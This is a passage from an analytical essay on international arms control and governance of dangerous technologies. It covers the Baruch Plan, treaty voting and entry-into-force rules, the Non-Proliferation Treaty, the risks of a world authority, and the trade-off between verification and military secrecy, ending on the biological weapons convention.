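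American support for the Baruch Plan was also weak. Many officials were relying on the bomb to defend Europe, and Baruch's own team wanted only a deal that required no substantial sacrifice from the United States. This suggests that the designers of an agreement have to find another way to serve the weapon's purpose, in this case troops or alliances, before asking its owner to give it up.

Others blame the order of the steps. The obvious remedy is to design stages that let either side stop after any of them without having lost ground, but this is hard when only one side has bombs. An equal exchange of secrets might have required Washington to reveal how few bombs it had. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the two sides may disagree about what each concession is worth. They think equal strength in both nuclear and conventional forces would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

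Inspection was a further obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have been thorough enough to satisfy Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. A designer who accepts this should work on ways to verify compliance before drafting a charter.

Confusion also contributed to the failure. Truman chose Baruch for his standing in Congress, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's. He also made removing the veto his central issue, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it strategically irrelevant. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the only serious sanction was war, and the other states could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and Lippmann were right about violations by a great power. Removing the veto might have mattered more against a small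 state protected by a great power, because the others could have imposed sanctions without risking a world war. But it was not worth losing an agreement over. Negotiators should ask what they would do differently with and without each contested clause.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough. They also warn that this is a single case, and that far less is known about Soviet decisions than American ones. The explanations about sequence and inspection are probably the most useful to someone designing an agreement, because those problems could keep two governments from reaching one even if both sincerely wanted it. Talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

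### Decision rules that work, and their limits

States sometimes let others outvote them. Suppose five states face ten decisions, each of which gives four states a gain of 3 and the fifth a loss of 4, with the losses shared evenly. Under unanimity nothing passes. Under majority rule each state wins eight times and loses twice, for a net gain of 16. Now add an eleventh decision in which four states gain 3 and one, chosen at random, loses 100. Each state's expected total falls to −1.6, so it would do better to keep its veto. The rules below follow this pattern, in that states have given up the veto over many modest decisions but kept it over the few that could ruin them.

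| Rule | How a decision passes | What it can carry | What states kept out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council vote | 9 of 15 members, with no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US | Sanctions or force against a particular state, binding on all UN members | Action against a permanent member or a state it protects |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | The same vote, used to make general law | A duty on every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | States' own arsenals |
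| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Faster or deeper cuts in listed chemicals, binding on every party | New chemicals, which need an amendment that binds only those who ratify it |
| Tacit acceptance in the 1974 convention on safety at sea | Two-thirds adopt, and the change takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object | Technical standards for ships | The treaty's articles and general provisions; a state that objects in time is exempt |

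The veto protects the five permanent members from the Council, and they can also veto any Charter amendment that would remove it. But as Hovi and Sprinz explain, the veto can also keep a measure in force. Any permanent member could have blocked the sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could stop the others from lifting them.

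Negotiators who cannot abolish a veto can still choose what happens when a state uses it, as they deliberately did in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

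Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw and prevent the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. The Security Council's fifteen members could bind more than 190 states this way without ratification. The resolution addresses Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability, where the danger comes from small groups, but does almost nothing about type 2a, where it comes from powerful actors. It passed partly because it did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons. A resolution also cannot provide the customs officers and laboratories that a poor state needs to comply.

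*Against Consent* argues that international lawyers give too much weight to how consent protects states and too little to how it blocks cooperation. Resolution 1540 only partly supports this argument. The Security Council could act without states' consent because the permanent members had little to lose and few governments wanted terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction. The permanent members would have more to lose from a rule on the great powers' own programmes, and governments would be less united behind it.

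The Montreal Protocol goes further, but in a narrower field. In 1990 its parties agreed to end production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. These adjustments took effect without ratification, and a party could opt out only by leaving the treaty. In practice the parties have made adjustments by consensus, but a government negotiates differently when it knows others could outvote it. Trade restrictions and a fund for poorer members also discouraged parties from leaving.

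Tacit acceptance solves the problem of slow ratification, but opponents can still block an amendment before it is adopted. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and governments were so slow to reply that a series of amendments adopted from 1966 onwards never took effect. The 1974 convention made silence count as consent. This works for technical matters such as lifeboats and fire doors. But when governments tried to use a similar procedure in October 2025 to put a price on shipping emissions, opponents led by the United States and Saudi Arabia fought the adoption itself, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone it for a year.

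These rules are a reason to divide a treaty on a dangerous technology into two parts. Each state would have to consent to the central bargain, such as giving up a class of weapon, but a majority could update a technical annex, such as a list of controlled equipment. This works only if the majority cannot use the annex to change the bargain. Adjusting a limit on computing power, for example, may look like a technical update but determine which countries can compete.

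### Minimum participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have joined. Suppose there are ten states, and any state that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 7. If *k* states join, each member gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*. With four members, each member gets 2 and is better off than with no treaty, but each of the six outsiders gets 12.

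If the treaty takes effect with four members, a fifth state has no reason to join, since it would get 5 by joining and 12 by staying out. If the treaty needs all ten, a single refusal blocks it. Each state then gets 20 by joining and nothing by refusing, so all ten join.

Members may not enforce the requirement that all ten states join before the treaty takes effect. If nine have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine could drop the requirement and get 17 each instead of nothing. The tenth would then get 27, so it will stay out if it expects them to give in. The requirement works only if the others would really let the treaty fail. That is easier to believe of disarmament than of pollution, because few states would give up a decisive weapon while a rival kept one. But the requirement also lets any rival block the treaty for everyone.

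The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, shows how giving named states a veto can block a treaty. It needs ratification by 44 named states, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not even signed, and it has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. A threshold based on share of the activity stops a treaty from taking effect with too little participation to matter, and it does so without giving named states a veto. But it can still make one state's ratification indispensable. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the agreement could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

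### How the route fails

Deadlock usually appears first in disputes over procedure. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the test ban, and in most years since, its members have been unable to carry out an agreed programme of work. When governments argue for months about an agenda, at least one of them probably prefers no result.

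Dilution is harder to notice because the talks seem to be going well. Membership grows and a text appears on time, but its limits require only what every member already does. A simple check is to ask which governments would have to change what they are doing, and by what date. A broad forum with no binding power, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, may still be useful for exchanging information, but it cannot restrain a state that wants to race.

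Hold-outs become visible between signature and ratification, when governments praise the treaty but wait for one another to ratify, or an indispensable state asks for concessions on unrelated subjects. By then the requirements for entry into force are fixed, so negotiators should work out beforehand which states those requirements make indispensable and what each is likely to ask for.

An institution that starts well can still fall under the control of the member slowest to agree. Staff stop proposing what that member would block, and inspectors' reports become vaguer or arrive later. The more ambitious members start meeting elsewhere. They may get more done there, but they often leave out the state they most need to restrain.

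## Choose or combine the routes, and limit the power they create

The two routes can usually be combined. A dominant state can ask others to sign a treaty that it then enforces, or a treaty body can leave enforcement to its strongest members. How to combine them depends partly on their different weaknesses.

| | Hegemonic route | Multilateral route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once the dominant state decides | Slow, unless members have agreed in advance to act without a new vote |
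| Reach | Weak and dependent states, but not one that can hit back | Every state that joins, which may not include the most dangerous one |
| Legitimacy | Low, especially if the dominant state exempts itself | Higher, because members helped write the rule |
| Durability | Lasts as long as the lead and the will to use it | Can outlast its founders, but may become a formality |
| Risk of getting there | Rivals may race or attack before the lead is decisive | Little risk of provoking war, but states may keep arming during years of talks |
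| Risk of abuse once there | High, since no outsider can restrain the dominant state | Lower while members share power, but high if one faction captures a strong institution |

The dominant state's willingness to act depends partly on its domestic politics. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons to material power and to a domestic consensus that made American promises credible over the long term. A single election can damage that consensus.

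The risk of abuse is hard to remove because an authority needs much the same powers to act decisively as to dominate. The clearest example is the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom suggests a world institution might keep. Once every state had disarmed, whoever commanded the arsenal could destroy any country without fear of retaliation. Without it, the institution would be less dangerous to its members, but a state that had hidden twenty warheads could defy the institution.

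### The non-proliferation regime

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main example of combining the routes. Nearly every state has joined it, and two rival superpowers backed it. A photograph in Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) shows the American ambassador signing the treaty on 1 July 1968 beside Andrei Gromyko, who had opposed the Baruch Plan 22 years earlier.

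The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

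In the 1950s the superpowers separately began sharing nuclear technology with their own allies, as the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts. Soon afterwards they jointly created the IAEA to put safeguards on such help.

Scholars used to explain the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel through which the superpowers kept other states weak. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that neither explanation works without the other. Suppose forty states could build a bomb, stopping each one takes 5 units of effort, and the superpowers will put in at most 30 between them. If all forty want a bomb, stopping them would take 200 units, so the superpowers do not try. If thirty-six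 would go without as long as the others did, the superpowers need to coerce only four, which takes 20 units. The thirty-six hold back because they expect the superpowers to succeed.

The superpowers also had to act together. If one disciplined its allies while the other let its allies arm, the first would bear the burden of enforcement and weaken its own side. Coe and Vaynman support their theory with records of the negotiations and a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

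Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' unhappy experience with allies that had acquired the bomb, such as France and China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017). He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it. The disagreement matters to anyone hoping to repeat the success. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals will cooperate once their own allies become troublesome, but if Nuti is right, they may first have to become equally vulnerable to each other.

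### What American pressure added

The United States did much more than sign the treaty. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes how, for some seventy years, it used security guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies. Gavin says the United States wanted protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action. This self-interest probably helped the policy last, but it also gave other governments reason to suspect that non-proliferation was a way of keeping them weak.

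The policy sometimes gave way to other aims. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions are more effective than their record suggests, because the record leaves out governments that were deterred from starting a weapons programme. States that have already started one usually continue under sanctions. Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Seven depend on American trade or protection and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other three are isolated, go ahead, and persist when sanctions come. Sanctions would then appear to have failed in every case where they were imposed, although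 the threat of them had deterred seven of the ten governments.

Miller tested the argument on data from 1950 to 2000 and on South Korea and Taiwan. He found that the threat deterred dependent states after the late 1970s, when Congress made it credible by writing sanctions into law. His result also shows a limit of the hegemonic route, because the threat has little force against states that don't depend on the hegemon. During the Cold War, many such states depended on Moscow instead, which is one reason Soviet cooperation was valuable. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, likewise treats the superpowers' private threats and bribes as an efficient part of the multilateral regime rather than an alternative to it.

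### Whether the treaty itself made a difference

More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons and nine have them today, but that does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, eighty with no interest in the bomb might join the treaty while twenty that want to keep the option stay out. If ten of those twenty then started a weapons programme, the share of states with programmes would be zero among members and 50 per cent among non-members, even if joining changed nobody's mind.

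Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record of joining treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments, then adjusted for that willingness when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. By Fuhrmann and Lupu's count, reported in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen earlier studies had found less proliferation among members, and the other seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

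The method is an improvement, but a government's willingness to sign treaties may reveal little about its reasons for wanting a bomb. Nearly every state is now a member, so there are few non-members for comparison, and India, Israel and Pakistan are unusual countries to compare with others. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of superpower pressure, since the same pressure could make a government both sign and comply. On Coe and Vaynman's account, asking how much the treaty would have achieved without enforcement may not be very useful, because the two were designed to work together.

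### Unequal terms and failures

Since the 1960s, India has objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into two classes. It never joined, and in 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted India from rules that barred most nuclear trade with it. States that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to nuclear technology could reasonably feel cheated.

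According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only state to have left the treaty, came close to doing so. It made plutonium as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Many other members think the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. World stockpiles kept growing for sixteen years after the treaty came into force, and although they have fallen a long way since 1986, none of the five has disarmed. In 2017, the frustrated majority adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

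The inequality also helped the NPT succeed where the Baruch Plan failed. Like Resolution 1540, the treaty required very little of the strongest states. It is therefore good evidence that rivals can jointly keep a weapon from third parties, but not that they can give one up.

It may not be repeatable even for third parties. In the Maddux forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether a rising China would share the Soviet interest in enforcement, and what happens if the United States can no longer bear the burden. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would erode the regime, but argues that cooperation would still serve all three.

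### The case against concentrated authority

Bostrom himself gives several reasons to fear a strong global institution. It could reduce useful competition and diversity among states. It would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative. It would also be further from the people it governed than any national government, so they might see it as less legitimate, and it could become sluggish or drift from the public interest.

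The economist Bryan Caplan gives a specific reason to fear capture. Totalitarian regimes have usually softened after a change of leader, and he explains in an Econlib preview of his argument (2005) why they struggle to prevent this. While freer countries exist, a regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant and remain totalitarian indefinitely.

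In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand at 5 per cent. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that the figures involve guesswork. Taken at face value, they mean that merging all countries into one would have to cut the risk of comparable catastrophes by about 25 percentage points to offset the added risk of totalitarianism.

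In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to one power that absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of free states instead. This would avoid despotism, but with no power to coerce its members, it could not stop one determined to build a weapon.

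Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) disputes the assumption that an authority able to prevent a catastrophe would do so. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A world government would have similar incentives, and it would always have a reason to suppress anyone who might replace it. Tabarrok expects such a government to increase the overall risk of catastrophe. He would rather speed up invention so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones or soon after them.

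Protective inventions sometimes help, as missile submarines did in the Cold War. But they may not come in time, and they also have to be deployed. A vaccine must reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once.

### How far a narrow mandate answers the fear

Bostrom's main reply is that his argument supports only a narrow capacity, which leaves most of government to the states. Caplan's 25 per cent estimate assumes a world with a single country, and most of his mechanism requires rival societies to disappear. A body that inspected uranium plants in 190 independent countries would leave those societies in place.

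But an authority with a narrow mandate can have instruments that work just as well for other purposes. An army raised to seize illegal warheads could also seize a parliament. A power to cut off reactor fuel is much harder to misuse in this way, though the authority could still use it to blackmail a country that relies on nuclear electricity. The designer should therefore limit the authority's instruments as well as its mandate, choosing those least useful for anything else.

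Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm conditions could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since governments often take sweeping powers during emergencies. But the careful project could also create powers that a later government misuses, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that it may be prudent to start with particular fields, for example by tightening oversight of biological laboratories, although that protects against only some dangers. A mistake in one field would also be easier to undo than a mistake in a general world authority.

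### Safeguards, and what they cost in an emergency

A limited mandate causes delay mainly when states disagree about whether a case falls within it. Someone then has to rule on the question, and a state that is cheating will prolong the dispute for as long as it can. The founders can reduce the delay by listing the prohibited activities in advance and letting the authority act while a court considers the objection.

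Requiring permission from several independent parties, as Bostrom suggests for surveillance systems, is a stronger check. Suppose an authority has five keyholders who decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 95 per cent chance of approving a genuine emergency request in time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive request passes | Chance that a genuine emergency request passes in time |
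|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring unanimity instead of four approvals out of five reduces an already small risk of abuse, but it blocks nearly a quarter of genuine emergency requests. The other figures depend heavily on the keyholders deciding independently. If three of them answer to the same great power and always decide together, the chance that an abusive request passes under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.9 per cent to 10 per cent.

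The number of approvals can also vary with the action. Two keyholders might be enough to order a three-day halt at a suspect plant, while four would have to approve the use of force. Letting action go ahead unless enough members object can save time too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the executive council has twelve hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority. A fast procedure may not be enough, however, since no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

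Bostrom's "structured transparency" would also limit what a decision-maker sees to the facts she needs, with names and irrelevant details removed. An automated system could do this quickly for questions its designers had anticipated, but it would delay inspectors who needed to see something unexpected. It should therefore include a way to widen their access, again with several parties' permission. Structured transparency also does nothing to restrain an authority that already has overwhelming force.

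Expiry dates can remove the authority's powers just before it needs them, though they do not slow individual decisions. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. A known end date also weakens enforcement, because there is no later round in which others can retaliate against a state that cheats in the final year.

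The NPT shows the opposite danger. Its original 25-year term gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage over those with them. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely in return for unenforceable political commitments on disarmament. A compromise is to make the ban permanent and let only the emergency powers expire. Members would have to renew the authority's right to use force every few years, but the weapons would stay illegal even if members failed to agree on renewal.

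### Restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that a world of unrestrained states and a world with one ruler are both dangerous once people can destroy one another quickly. He described a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which the members restrain one another and the institutions they share, so that nobody commands the whole.

His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias, and the constitution divided a fairly weak central government into branches that could block each other. The example has limits. The states shared a language and had just fought a war as allies. The arrangement also protected slavery for seven decades and ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

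For nuclear weapons, mutual restraint means deep arms control. States reduce their arsenals and make the remaining weapons slow to use, but don't hand them to a world government. This is the weakest of the designs if a breakout happens, because no central force is ready to respond and the members must agree on what to do. But it can also give them more time to respond. If states store their warheads apart from their missiles, under inspection, and need six months to put them back together, a council that takes six weeks to decide is fast enough.

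## Make compliance visible without exposing military secrets

Storing warheads apart from their missiles gives other states time to respond only if they would notice someone putting the two back together. That requires inspection, but an inspector who confirms that the warheads are in storage also learns where they are kept and how well the state guards them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer arms and save much of that money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let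 its rival inspect.

### Two requirements that may conflict

The model has two states, A and B, that divide something they both want. B might arm, and A wants to know whether it has. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted inspectors. But inspectors also see things that would help A in a war, such as the layout of a base or a shortage of ammunition.

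Without a deal, B arms and keeps the inspectors out. A already expects B to arm, so B keeps them out to hide whatever else they would see.

A deal spares both sides the cost of arming and conflict. Let S be the amount saved, V what B gets if the deal collapses, W what B can expect once it has armed, and δ the weight on the next round, as before. B can be trusted to comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

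The left side is the most B can lose by cheating. It equals the savings multiplied by the chance that A discovers the cheating, either because B succeeds and reveals its new strength or because A catches a failed attempt. The right side is what B expects to gain. This inequality is the *transparency requirement*, which sets a minimum for τ. The *security requirement* sets a maximum, because A must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal.

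Suppose the two states have 100 to divide over time. A conflict now would give A 54 and B 40 and destroy 6, so S is 6. Once armed, B could expect 70. If k is 2, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, A must detect at least 54 per cent of failed attempts. Its spies and satellites would catch only 20 per cent, so B has to admit inspectors. A must also give B enough to keep it from expelling the inspectors and arming, which leaves A with at most about 56.

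Inspections that raise detection to 60 per cent will work if what they reveal raises A's value from attacking only to 55. If it rises to 57, A would rather attack, so B refuses the inspections. If the danger grows in proportion to detection, B could safely accept inspections that catch about 50 per cent of attempts. That is too few for A, so no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had begun to arm and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. This assumes that the deal does not slow A's response, but a state that had scrapped its weapons or dismissed its engineers under a treaty would respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

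The trade-off is worse when the banned object is small, quick to make or similar to something legal, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It is also worse when those places hold other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. A limit of a hundred bombs needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs would matter less.

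### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his own life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not question its staff about the weapons without learning how he was protected. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether particular inspections would endanger the regime. Most senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to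 hide.

It is harder to accept Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later.

The period between the world wars offers a cleaner comparison, because the great powers limited some weapons and not others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one somehow. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies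 it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The superpowers faced the same problem. In a 1951 estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972 because, Coe and Vaynman argue, spy satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

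Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but settled on much narrower access after realizing that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which inspectors could see without much harm to the country's defences.

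The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off explains a substantial part of the failure to control arms, and it did not cause all of that spending. They call arms control "exceedingly rare". In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

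### When military and civilian uses look alike

A laboratory that makes vaccines may look exactly like one that makes weapons, whereas a warship looks different from a cargo ship. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors might learn.

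| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on espionage or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft, modern biotechnology: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Spacecraft moved into it around 1970. In 1978 the superpowers began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. It also would not let inspectors examine its satellites.

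Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few military and industrial uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. When West Germany discussed inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage against the country's nuclear firms, not about exposing the rest of its defences.

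This classification also suggests another reading of SALT I, and Vaynman and Volpe think satellites mattered less than a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched its missiles and spacecraft from similar pads. By 1971 it kept missiles in silos and launched much larger space rockets from well-known sites, so the Americans could tell them apart. Because satellites improved and the rockets became more distinctive at about the same time, we can't tell from this case which change was decisive.

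Vaynman and Volpe's coding involves judgement, and some cells contain few cases. They count the one treaty in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their theory because it lacks verification. That is fair if the theory predicts which treaties will work, but the convention shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check.

### How political change creates openings

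The trade-off does not explain why rivals reach a deal in one year and not another. Vaynman attributes part of the timing to domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest. Upheaval makes other states less sure of their earlier judgment of a government, whether they thought it trustworthy or dishonest.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies, and no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 15 without monitoring, 10 with light monitoring and 2 with heavy monitoring. Light monitoring itself lowers the state's payoff by 0.5, and heavy monitoring lowers it by 3.

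| Chance that the rival would cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75 | 8.5 | 6.4 | Informal restraint |
| 25% | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.0 | A lightly monitored treaty |
| 50% | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | A heavily monitored treaty |
| 90% | −12.5 | −8.5 | −3.8 | No deal |

A state that trusted its rival but becomes less sure moves down from the first row to the second, which Vaynman calls *hedging*. A state that expected cheating but becomes less sure moves up from the last row to the third, which she calls *risking*. Both changes lead to a treaty where there was none, and neither requires the state to think its rival has become a friend.

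The INF Treaty is her opening example of risking. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal. Negotiators can have a tested inspection plan ready for the next upheaval, even though they can't control when it comes. However, an agreement signed amid doubt may not survive the next change of government.

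### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It forbids states from making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Since vaccine makers and hospitals need many of the same agents, whether a stockpile violates the treaty depends largely on what its owner intends. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five members have a veto.

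The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of its three depositary governments, but it began expanding its weapons programme at about the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His defection did more to expose the programme than the convention's own procedures did. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after some seventeen years of violations.

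Negotiators then spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought the protocol failed both requirements. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier, but they had no agreed measure of how much riskier.

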